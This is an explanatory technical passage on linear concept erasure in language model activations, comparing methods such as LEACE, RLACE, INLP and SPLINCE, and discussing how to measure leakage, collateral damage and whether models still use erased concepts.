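After LEACE, probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on new instructions and 0.66 on new questions, so the eraser seems to have transferred. But this test also requires the probe to transfer, so a low score could also mean that the probe learned features of the fourth pair that were absent from the fifth. Probes trained on unedited activations scored 0.88 on new instructions, so most of what a probe learned from one pair did apply to another.

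Even without erasure, a probe can score much lower when the training and test datasets differ more. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUROC on three other question sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. A similar score after erasure would be almost no evidence about whether the eraser worked. To test whether an eraser transfers between datasets, a researcher should fit it on one dataset, apply it to another, and train the new probe on the second.

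### An early comparison on Llama-2

A 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat compared several ways of finding a concept direction. It used the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios and labels which one is more pleasant. One pair compares forgetting a mask when visiting a nursing home with forgetting it when visiting a pet store. The researchers fitted the directions on half of about 13,700 training pairs, trained a new classifier on the other half, and tested it on about 4,800 more pairs.

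Logistic regression gave the best direction for classification, with an accuracy of about 83%. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", which needs no training data, reached about 78%. But when the researchers deleted either of these directions, a new classifier did as well as one on the unedited activations. Deleting the difference in means worked about as well as LEACE. The only other direction that worked well was the main axis of variation in the differences between paired activations.

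The experiment also confirmed that a classifier's score depends on which data it is trained on. After LEACE or difference-in-means removal, a classifier scored about 50% when trained on the half of the data used to fit the eraser, and higher when trained on the other half.

The model is now old and the test covers a single concept, but the result is what the theory predicts.

### RLACE

INLP finds its directions one at a time. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead looks for the projection that leaves the best possible probe with the highest loss:

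$$\min_{w}\;\max_{P}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\;w\cdot Px_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the probe's loss, and $P$ can be any projection that deletes a chosen number of directions. Training alternates between improving the probe and changing the projection to defeat it. Because this can be unstable, the method first searches over a larger, smoother set of matrices (the "relaxed" in its name) and converts the result into a projection at the end.

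For a two-class concept, a one-direction version of RLACE that trains perfectly should find the direction that difference-in-means removal gets by subtraction.

Cho and colleagues used RLACE and INLP to erase answer correctness from five models. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Before | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
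| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Other results in the paper help explain why RLACE did so well. After reducing the activations to a few dimensions, Cho and colleagues detected correct answers about as well from the distance to each class mean as with a trained probe. In Qwen2-7B, a classifier that also allowed for differences in spread had an AUROC only 0.01 higher than the linear probe's. The classes therefore differ mainly in their means, which linear erasers are designed to equalise.

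The RLACE scores are still weaker evidence than they look, because the description of the test doesn't specify whether the researchers trained a new probe after erasure, or on which examples. An old probe, or a new one trained on the data used to fit RLACE, could score close to 0.5 even if a probe trained on separate data could detect some of the concept. Both the Llama-2 experiment and Razdan and Balamurugan's showed leakage above chance with separate data.

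RLACE's success also does not show that correctness occupies a single direction. Cho and colleagues point out that deleting one direction is enough to defeat linear probes for any two-class concept, even if the model represents it along eight directions. They estimated that correctness occupies at most five dimensions, using a different method that swaps parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers.

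RLACE needs more tuning than LEACE. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* compares RLACE with INLP in CLIP, a vision model, using synthetic drawings that vary in layout, shape and stroke. RLACE removed the concepts best, but 75,000 training steps often gave worse results than 10,000, and deleting 15 or more directions hurt performance. INLP was at a disadvantage because it deleted only one direction, which is not generally enough to remove layout or shape, since each had three values. It was limited to one direction because deleting more damaged every concept.

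### Scoring with a probe that stays fixed

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) rated both INLP and RLACE much less favourably in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They edited grammatical number in BERT's activations, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden. They fitted the edits on 40% of the sentences, trained probes to evaluate the edits on another 40%, and tested on the remaining 20%. They trained the probes on unedited activations and did not retrain them after the edits.

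The two erasers were compared with four edits that switch singular to plural or the reverse. Three follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe until its prediction changes. The fourth, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation across their decision boundaries instead of deleting their directions from it.

Each edit received a completeness score from 0 to 1. For a switch, this is the probability that the judging probe assigns to the new value. For an erasure it is

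$$1-2\,\lvert p-\tfrac12\rvert,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". In BERT's final layer, AlterRep scored 1.00, the gradient-based edits between 0.73 and 0.89, INLP 0.33 and RLACE 0.30. These scores come from the settings that gave each method the best balance between completeness and preserving another property.

Completeness does not measure how much information about the concept remains after erasure. If a probe confidently predicts "plural" for every erased sentence, the eraser's completeness is 0, even though those predictions contain no information about number. An eraser that perfectly switches singular and plural scores 1, but a new probe could learn to reverse the switch and recover every sentence's original number.

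Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the low scores. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so no real input produces an activation with number erased. Probes trained only on activations from real inputs may therefore respond to erased ones unpredictably.

A fixed probe cannot show that an eraser has removed the concept, but it can still be useful for interpretability. The rest of the model is also fixed, so it may respond to an edit more like the fixed probe than like a newly trained one.

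### Are probes reliable enough for this job?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even a perfectly accurate probe may use the wrong features. They prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

For example, suppose the first coordinate represents grammatical number and the second represents whether the sentence is a question. Plural sentences lie at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and singular ones at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$, with all four points equally common. The first coordinate alone classifies every sentence correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also always correct, but its margin is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so training selects it.

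Deleting this probe's direction moves $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to the same point, so those sentences lose information about both their number and whether they are questions. It moves $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$ to $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, where number is still readable.

The difference in means is $(4,0)$, so difference-in-means removal and LEACE do not change the question coordinate. They avoid the mistake only because number and being a question are uncorrelated here.

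Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers trained not to use the concept, so an ideal eraser would leave their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasure, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On synthetic text in which the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, INLP first made the classifier more dependent on the concept. When the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing the concept in the text changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

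The same correlations make leakage hard to interpret, as in Guerner and colleagues' example of the two verbs. If the task and concept labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe for the concept may score 80% after a perfect erasure by predicting the task label instead. It could also score 80% by using what remains of the concept, so the score alone does not show whether the erasure was perfect.

Canby and colleagues offer two replies. First, they say that earlier critics studied whether someone could train a model to use the concept again, while interpretability researchers want to know whether an existing model already uses it. That description only partly fits the INLP experiments, in which Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the language model beforehand but kept the task classifier fixed during erasure. The reply also does not help a company that wants to hide gender from a hiring classifier,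 because the company may train a new classifier on the erased activations.

Second, they reply that the critics tested only linear erasure, and that edits that switch a concept's value do better. AlterRep's high score supports the claim about switching, since AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but switches the concept's value instead of erasing it. But switching can't replace erasure when the goal is to remove the information.

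Better data can answer part of the objection. Canby and colleagues trained their judging probes on a subset of sentences in which the subject's number was independent of the number of a nearby noun, so using the noun could not improve a probe's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues propose a further check on the final classifier, using the examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation. They compare its accuracy $a$ on these examples with the accuracy $a^*$ of a classifier that does not use the concept:

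$$\text{spuriousness}=\left\lvert1-\frac{a}{a^*}\right\rvert.$$

A classifier that scores 60% where the clean one scores 80% has a spuriousness of 0.25. Both remedies require labels for the correlated property, so neither protects against a correlation the researcher has not noticed.

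## How is damage to everything else measured?

Researchers measure an eraser's damage by how far it moves the activations, how much it changes the model's predictions, or how well probes can still detect other concepts. These measures often give different results. To interpret any of them, researchers need to know how much damage a comparable edit with a different target would do.

### Five measures of damage

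The mean squared change, $E\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$, requires only the activations before and after the edit. Dividing it by the total variance of the activations makes layers and models easier to compare. An eraser can score well on this measure by leaving part of the concept in place, as in the earlier worked example. The measure also weights every direction equally, although later layers may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others.

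Cosine similarity between the original and edited activations is a common alternative, but it can stay high even when the damage is severe. Suppose every activation has a component of 10 along some shared direction and varies by about 1 around it. Replacing every activation with the mean would destroy all the information, yet the cosine would still be about $10/\sqrt{101}\approx0.995$.

The KL divergence compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit:

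$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the unedited model assigns to token $t$, and $p'(t)$ is the edited model's probability. Researchers average the result over many positions in a text. The average is zero only if the two models' predictions are identical.

KL divergence also counts the intended effects of erasure. If erasing grammatical number changes the probabilities after "the kids" from 90% "walk" and 10% "walks" to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), even though the erasure worked as intended. Damage is easier to isolate on text where the concept should make no difference. An edit can also cause serious errors while keeping the average divergence low. If it moves 1% of the probability to nonsense tokens at every position, the divergence is only about 0.01, but a 200-token answer would contain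 two nonsense tokens on average.

Perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts the $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ that actually occur in a text:

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p'(t_i)\right).$$

The bits per byte reported earlier for LLaMA 7B express the same loss in different units. Unlike KL divergence, perplexity shows whether predictions got better or worse, but opposite changes on different tokens can cancel out. For example, if an edit changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, perplexity stays at 2.5.

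Accuracy on unrelated tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, is closer to what a user would notice. But an answer changes only when a different option becomes the most likely, so the model can lose a lot of information before its accuracy falls. Small drops in accuracy are also hard to detect, because with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points in each direction.

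The fifth measure, used in the MANCE experiments, is the accuracy of probes for a preserved concept. It covers only labelled concepts, and the result depends on whether the researcher retrains the probe after the edit. A retrained, unregularised linear probe is equally accurate after LEACE and difference-in-means removal of a two-class concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the same holds for any two linear erasers that delete the same directions. The accuracy of a probe trained before the edit can differ between such erasers.

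### When the target and preserved concepts correlate

If two concepts correlate, removing one completely has to damage the other. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, all of them surgeons or nurses, and that 80% of the men are surgeons and 80% of the women are nurses. A probe for profession can then also predict gender if we label every predicted surgeon "man" and every predicted nurse "woman".

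Let $A$ be the probe's accuracy for profession and $a=0.8$ the share of people who fit the pattern. The guess about gender is correct whenever the predicted profession is correct and the person fits the pattern. This happens for at least a fraction $A+a-1$ of people. If the best probe for gender has accuracy $L$ after erasure, then $A+a-1\le L$, or

$$A\le 1+L-a.$$

When erasure reduces gender accuracy to 50%, no probe for profession can exceed 70%. This limit applies to every eraser, linear or nonlinear.

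### SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues developed SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version) to erase a concept while protecting information about a chosen task. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the activations $x$ and the concept $z$ zero. It also keeps the covariance with the task label $y$ unchanged:

$$P\Sigma_{xz}=0,\qquad P\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}.$$

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that the second condition is stronger than preserving the size of the task covariance. An edit could preserve that size but rotate the covariance into a direction that later layers do not use.

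For activations with mean zero, the smallest edit that meets both conditions is

$$P=W^{+}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W.$$

$W$ is the same whitening matrix as in LEACE. The columns of $U$ span the whitened directions perpendicular to the concept covariance. The columns of $V$ span the directions of the task covariance and every direction perpendicular to both covariances. Multiplying by $U^\top$ removes the concept component, and multiplying the result by $V(U^\top V)^{-1}$ rebuilds the activation with the task covariance intact. LEACE uses $U$ in place of $V$. The two methods are the same when the concept and task covariances are perpendicular after whitening.

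SPLINCE is useful mainly when the classifier or the rest of the model stays fixed. For a two-class task, it preserves the gap between any fixed linear readout's average scores for the two classes, but the readout's accuracy can still change.

For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target concept is $z=x_1$, and the property to preserve is $y=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, so $z$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.6. Before erasure, the model's existing readout for $y$ is perfect.

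| | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edited activation | $(0,\;x_2)$ | $(0.75x_2,\;x_2)$ |
| Mean squared change | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Existing readout's covariance with $y$ (1.00 before) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Existing readout's mean squared error (0 before) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Share of variance in $y$ that a new readout explains | 64% | 64% |

SPLINCE preserves the covariance by amplifying the remaining component. The existing readout then gives $1.25x_2$ instead of $0.8x_2$, which increases its squared error. A new readout works equally well after either edit because both edited activations contain only $x_2$.

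In this setting, the mean squared change for SPLINCE is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between concept and task. At a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 10, compared with 1 for LEACE. If both properties covary with exactly the same direction, no linear edit can meet both conditions.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than LEACE and SAL at classifying biographies by profession, where they refitted the classifier with regularisation. It also did better on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes, where they did not retrain the language model. SPLINCE needs labels for whatever the researcher wants to preserve, and it does not specifically protect anything else.

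### Control interventions

The simplest control is to delete the same number of random directions, but this often changes the activations too little. In Razdan and Balamurugan's persona experiments, it changed them only about a quarter as much as LEACE did.

An energy-matched control moves the activations by the same mean squared distance as the eraser. Matching both energy and rank can be difficult. If an eraser deletes one direction and has four times the energy of deleting a random direction, subtracting twice the activation's component along the random direction would match both. But this reflects the activation about the mean and deletes nothing. Deleting about four random directions would match the energy but not the rank. A compromise is to draw random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which makes high-variance directions more likely.

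Jayadev Billa used energy-matched controls in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. He used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence implies another) at each of BERT-base's 12 layers. He then measured how much closer together this brought the activations of minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ mainly in the concept. The table shows the relative reduction in distance.

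| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

For the random edits, every average at these layers was between −0.7% and 0.1%, so the effect of LEACE came from the directions it removed, not just the size of the edit. But even the largest effect left about 90% of the distance between paired inputs intact.

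Billa also tested whether erasing each concept affected the relevant tasks but not the others. Eight of 11 checks passed. One failure involved predicting words such as "not" in template sentences, which BERT did with 96.3% accuracy before erasure. Billa considers this task too easy to reveal an effect. In another, erasing negation slightly improved average performance across the deeper layers on a task it should have impaired, although accuracy at layer 6 fell from 59% to 45.7%.

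The third failed check required cosine similarity to stay above 0.95 after erasing entailment. Billa reports failures at three layers, but two of the three values he lists, 0.953 and 0.964, would pass. He describes the erasure analysis as supporting evidence, not a main contribution of the paper.

A third type of control fits the same eraser to shuffled labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure does damage even when there is no concept to find. The resulting edit does not match the energy of the real one. For LEACE, it is about as large, on average, as the edit from deleting one random direction.

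*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* examines AION-1, a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. The researchers erased a measure of spatial extent after the first of 12 layers and tested the effect on redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. They fitted the erasers on 54,204 galaxies and tested new probes on another 13,551. The table gives each probe's $R^2$.

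| Probe | Unedited | LEACE | LEACE with shuffled labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial extent, where the edit was made | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Redshift, where the edit was made | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, after the last layer | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The shuffled-label eraser barely affected either probe at the layer where it was applied, but it lowered the redshift score at the last layer by about 0.01, which a damage test at the edited layer would have missed. Using the real labels lowered that score by a further 0.043, with a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.047. The interval reflects variation between galaxies but not between shuffles, because the researchers used only one shuffle.

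With the same control, the researchers also found a badly fitted eraser elsewhere in the study. They wanted to erase information about dust from the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. When they fitted LEACE on averages over tokens, even the shuffled-label version harmed redshift predictions more than setting the head's entire output to zero, so they fitted the eraser on individual tokens instead. Without the control, they could have mistaken the damage from poor fitting for evidence that the model needed the dust information.

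### Can erasure improve other uses of the activations?

Erasing an unwanted concept can make other information easier to use. Text embeddings represent each document as a single vector, and users often compare documents by the distance between their vectors. Documents with similar content can lie far apart because they come from different sources or are in different languages. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied such cases, using LEACE to erase the source or language from the vectors of ten embedding models.

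In one test, researchers grouped newspaper articles and summaries of US congressional bills into 21 clusters. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For MiniLM, a small embedding model, erasing the source raised purity from 0.346 to 0.507. For another model, E5-small, erasing the source from executive orders and newspaper articles raised purity only from 0.289 to 0.290.

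Another test used German and Italian summaries of Swiss court decisions. With E5-large, the nearest document to a summary was its counterpart in the other language 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after. Across the paired datasets, gains were larger where the main axis of variation explained more of the total variance (correlation 0.79), probably because that axis often represented the source or language.

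A trained probe for topic might have gained much less from erasure, because it can learn to ignore the direction that represents the source. Distance counts every direction equally, so a large difference in source can outweigh a small difference in topic. Whether erasure helps or harms therefore depends partly on how people use the activations.

To look for side effects, Fan and colleagues tested two of their erasers on unrelated benchmarks, using two embedding models. Average scores did not fall on legal retrieval, news retrieval or sentence similarity, and the score on one legal task rose from 0.197 to 0.218. Each eraser removed only one direction out of several hundred, so large losses were unlikely. But the benchmarks could detect damage, because scores fell sharply when they erased the main axes of variation instead of using LEACE.

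Erasure is more likely to do harm when topic and source correlate. If most documents about immigration were bills, erasing the source would also remove some information about immigration. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LEACE can distort relevant content in this way, and an average over all topics could hide the loss. Erasure did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each.

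### Combining removal and damage

With a Pareto curve, researchers don't have to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. They plot leakage against damage for each eraser at several settings, and keep a point unless another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. In the persona experiments, no setting of INLP beat LEACE on either leakage or relative change, so no weighting of the two measures could have put INLP ahead.

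The settings have to vary something that affects leakage, such as the number of deleted directions. Subtracting only part of a direction does not work, because that edit is invertible and leaves linear leakage unchanged.

Another approach is to set a limit on damage, such as a loss of at most two percentage points on unrelated tasks, and compare leakage within that limit. This suits a user with a firm requirement, but changing the limit may change which method leaks least.

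Canby and colleagues combine completeness, which the previous section described, with a score for selectivity. They train a probe for a second property before the edit and compare its output distributions before and after, $p$ and $p'$:

$$S=1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,p')}{m}.$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and $m$ is the largest possible distance from $p$. In "the boy with the keys", the target is the grammatical number of "boy" and the second property is the grammatical number of "keys". If an edit lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is 0.3 and $m$ is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67.

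Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, which lowers its reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores. Because reliability is calculated from completeness, it also has the weaknesses of that measure. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity for every method they tested, and no method was reliable at every layer of BERT. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may be more complete but also cause more collateral damage, which makes changes in behaviour harder to explain. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

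The choice of combined score can reverse a ranking of erasure methods. Suppose probes predict both the target and the preserved concept with 90% accuracy before erasure, where chance is 50%. After each erasure, the researcher trains new probes. The removal score is the share of the target probe's 40-point advantage over chance that disappears, and the preservation score is the share of the preserved concept probe's advantage that remains.

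| | Eraser A | Eraser B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy for the target concept | 52% | 64% |
| Accuracy for the preserved concept | 70% | 80% |
| Removal score | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Preservation score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary average | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Erasers A and B are both on the Pareto curve. A scores better on the ordinary average, and B on the harmonic mean. A researcher who allows a loss of at most 10 points on the preserved concept would have to choose B, while one who needs leakage below 55% would have to choose A.

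If the two concepts agree on 80% of examples, the earlier limit $1+L-a$ allows at most 72% accuracy on the preserved concept for A and 84% for B. A is 2 points below its limit and B is 4 points below, so A may have caused less avoidable damage even though it looked more destructive.

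## Does the model stop using an erased concept?

A model can go on using a concept after a researcher has tried to erase it, and probes can read concepts that the model never uses. Research on erasure therefore has to keep three claims apart:

- A probe can read the concept from the activations.
- The model uses the concept to compute its output.
- The edited model no longer shows a behaviour that depends on the concept.

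A probe may still detect a plural subject at the full stop of "The kids walk the dog.", although the next word hardly depends on whether the subject was plural. An edit may also make the model write "the kids walks" by disturbing one component that determines verb endings, while the activations still encode the plural subject.

Running the edited model shows only whether the behaviour has gone. A researcher also has to train a new probe after the edit to learn whether the model needed the concept.

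| New probe after the edit | Model's behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still reads the concept | Unchanged | Nothing about need, because the model may be using what remains |
| Still reads the concept | Worse | The model depends on the deleted directions, though the concept is still available |
| At chance | Unchanged | The model does not need what a linear probe could read at that place |
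| At chance | Worse than after a random edit | The model needs something in the deleted directions, perhaps a correlated property |

Even if a linear probe trained after erasure performs at chance, the model may still be using the concept, because its later layers are nonlinear and may recover information that a linear probe cannot.

### Amnesic probing and part-of-speech scrubbing

Scoring erasers by the model's behaviour goes back to amnesic probing, the method Elazar and colleagues used in the BERT experiments described earlier. They used INLP to delete a property just before the layer that predicts words. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy by 27.7 percentage points more than the random control did, while erasing information about where phrases start didn't lower it. Because INLP keeps deleting until new probes can't detect the property, the second result is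 much stronger evidence that BERT's last step doesn't need this information than an unchanged score after one deletion would be.

Removing random directions controls for the number of dimensions removed but not for other properties encoded in the chosen directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control. They gave BERT the deleted labels as an extra input and retrained the part of the model after the edit. If accuracy recovers, losing the labels can explain the original drop. But retraining may also repair other damage, so a recovery suggests this explanation without proving it.

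In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues extended the test to whole networks by scrubbing part-of-speech information from every layer. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error by 1.04 bits per byte. The unedited model's error is 2.21 bits per byte lower than that of a predictor using only word frequencies, so scrubbing removed 47% of the model's gain from context.

Nouns and verbs also differ in meaning and position, so equalising their mean activations removes some of that information too. We therefore can't conclude that part of speech accounts for nearly half of what the model gets from context.

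### Why deleting one direction is not a test of need

Many researchers run a cheaper experiment. They delete a single probe direction and treat a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept, or an unchanged score as evidence that it does not. Jiang tested whether either conclusion is justified, using small networks trained on three tasks:

- In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
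- In $S_3$, it tracks the result of successive rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values.
- In Dyck, it counts how many brackets are open, up to a maximum of ten.

The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. They included transformers, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained four networks from different random seeds for each of the 15 combinations of task and design.

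After one direction was deleted, new probes scored within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. For tasks with more than two classes, even deleting every direction the old probe used did not prevent this.

Jiang illustrates the problem with an activation that stores a concept $y$ twice, $h=(y,y)$. Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still recover $y$ perfectly. If the rest of the model also uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still available. If it uses the second, its accuracy does not change even though it may depend on $y$ completely.

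Difference-in-means removal would have worked in this example, because the class means differ along $(1,1)$ and deleting that direction removes both copies. Jiang's result is therefore evidence against deleting single *probe* directions.

Some single-direction results are uninformative because the activations barely vary along the deleted direction, so deleting it may change almost nothing. Researchers often rescale each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before they train a probe. To convert the probe's weights back to the original activations, they divide each weight by $\sigma_i$, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model on Parity, the probe direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting a larger subspace later destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task.

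The effect of deletion can also depend on the layer. On Dyck, probes on the four-layer Mamba reached perfect accuracy at two neighbouring layers. Deleting the probe direction at one of them removed 12–14% of the network's advantage over chance, while deleting it at the other removed none. In fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a larger model, deletion lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points at the most readable layer and by 46.3 points four layers earlier.

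Jiang's figures for Parity are inconsistent. In the main text, deleting one direction has an effect of between 0.0% and 4.9% for every architecture, but in an appendix the drops are 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. This weakens the claim that deleting a single direction made parity look unnecessary, but it doesn't affect the results from new probes.

### What happens when larger subspaces go

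Jiang then ran INLP, deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance or the number of deletions reached a limit. The score is the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{edited}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{chance}}},$$

where the three terms are the accuracy before the edit, after it, and from guessing. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model has fallen to chance.

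On Parity and $S_3$, the average relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. The INLP results therefore contradict the earlier impression that these networks hardly depended on the concept.

The next table gives the results for two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. The models' activations have 768 dimensions, and the limit was 256 deletions. Chance accuracy is 0.50 on Parity and 0.09 on Dyck.

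| Task and model | Mean directions deleted | New probe, before and after | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.98, 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Dyck, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.99, 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Dyck, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.99, 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

The Dyck results for Pythia are hard to interpret because deleting a random subspace of the same size did so much damage. The same problem arose in the small networks when Jiang deleted 100 of 128 directions. The comparison was clearer at 32 directions, where the small transformer lost 0.83 of its advantage over chance on Dyck, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The gap was narrower for the LSTM (0.57 compared with 0.28).

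Only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The drops varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

Incomplete erasure is a more serious problem for some of the results. In the small LSTM on Parity, a new probe still scored 86% after 100 deletions, yet the network had lost 0.97 of its advantage over chance. Because the concept was still present, this loss doesn't show that the network fails without it. The network's fixed output step may have been unable to read what remained. Jiang makes the same objection to single-direction deletion.

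The Parity results are also less surprising because the probed label is the answer the model has to output, and Jiang measured it in the last few layers. After the final layer, only a normalisation step and the output head remain. If the head is a linear classifier and no linear classifier can recover the answer, accuracy is almost guaranteed to fall sharply. Part of speech in BERT is a better test, because the label helps to predict the missing word but isn't the word itself.

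In contrast, one small Mamba network still solved Parity after INLP deleted 23 directions, even though a new probe scored only 51.4%, about chance. The network's normalisation step is nonlinear and might have exposed information that the probe missed.

This experiment would be cleaner with LEACE or difference-in-means removal. Either could equalise the class means by removing one direction for Parity and at most ten for Dyck, instead of up to 256. Removing equally few random directions would probably do little harm, so any effect of the erasure would be easier to see.

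### How an erased concept comes back

Unchanged behaviour can also mean that the model rebuilt the concept after the edit. This can easily happen through attention if the researcher edits only one token. Suppose a transformer has read "The kids near the tree" and has to predict "walk" or "walks". If an eraser removes the subject's grammatical number from the activation at "tree" in layer 10, attention in layer 11 can copy it from "kids" again.

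Editing every token at layer 10 blocks that route, but a later nonlinear layer can still make the concept linearly readable again. For example, the next feed-forward sub-layer could have one unit that responds to "kids", another that responds to "dogs", and so on, with each unit adding the same plural direction to the residual stream.

A researcher can train new probes at the edited layer and several later ones to check whether the model rebuilds the concept. Without that check, an unchanged output after erasure at layer 10 shows only that the model did not need the concept in linear form at that layer.

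How much a model can rebuild an erased concept depends on the computation that follows the edit. Jiang copied a single activation from one run of Mamba-130M into a run on a different input, at the second-to-last layer. This closed 97.5% of the gap in the correct answer's score on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck, although the last layer still received the wrong history at other positions. The last layer of this model evidently took little of the answer from those positions. Amnesic probing left even less room for rebuilding because Elazar and colleagues edited the activations just before word prediction.

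Erasing at every layer prevents the model from passing a rebuilt concept to the next layer in a form that a linear probe could read. The extra computation is small. For a two-class concept in LLaMA 7B, each eraser takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 200 million in the layer itself.

The main drawback of scrubbing is that its results are hard to interpret. Each eraser moves the activations a little further from what the next layer was trained to process, and these changes can accumulate over 32 layers. A poor eraser makes this much worse, as the earlier SAL result on LLaMA 7B showed. The rise in error after scrubbing therefore reflects both the model's dependence on the concept and the accumulated damage.

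Scrubbing also doesn't show where the model uses the concept. The extra 1.04 bits per byte in LLaMA 7B could have come from a few layers or from all of them. Starting the erasure at successively later layers would help locate the effect, since it would not affect any use of the concept before the starting layer.

### How well does erasure estimate a concept's effect?

The previous experiments have no correct answer to compare with, because nobody knows how much BERT relies on part of speech. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues supply reference answers by controlling how the text is written. They specify a causal model of the concepts behind a text, such as a patient's symptoms. They then change one concept, work out the consequences for the others, and have a language model write the text again with all random choices and background details unchanged. The reference effect is the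 difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts.

Erasing a concept from the activations and measuring how far the prediction moves gives another estimate of the same effect. LIBERTy scores such estimates on error distance, which compares the estimated and reference effects directly, and on order-faithfulness, which measures whether the estimate ranks two changes correctly.

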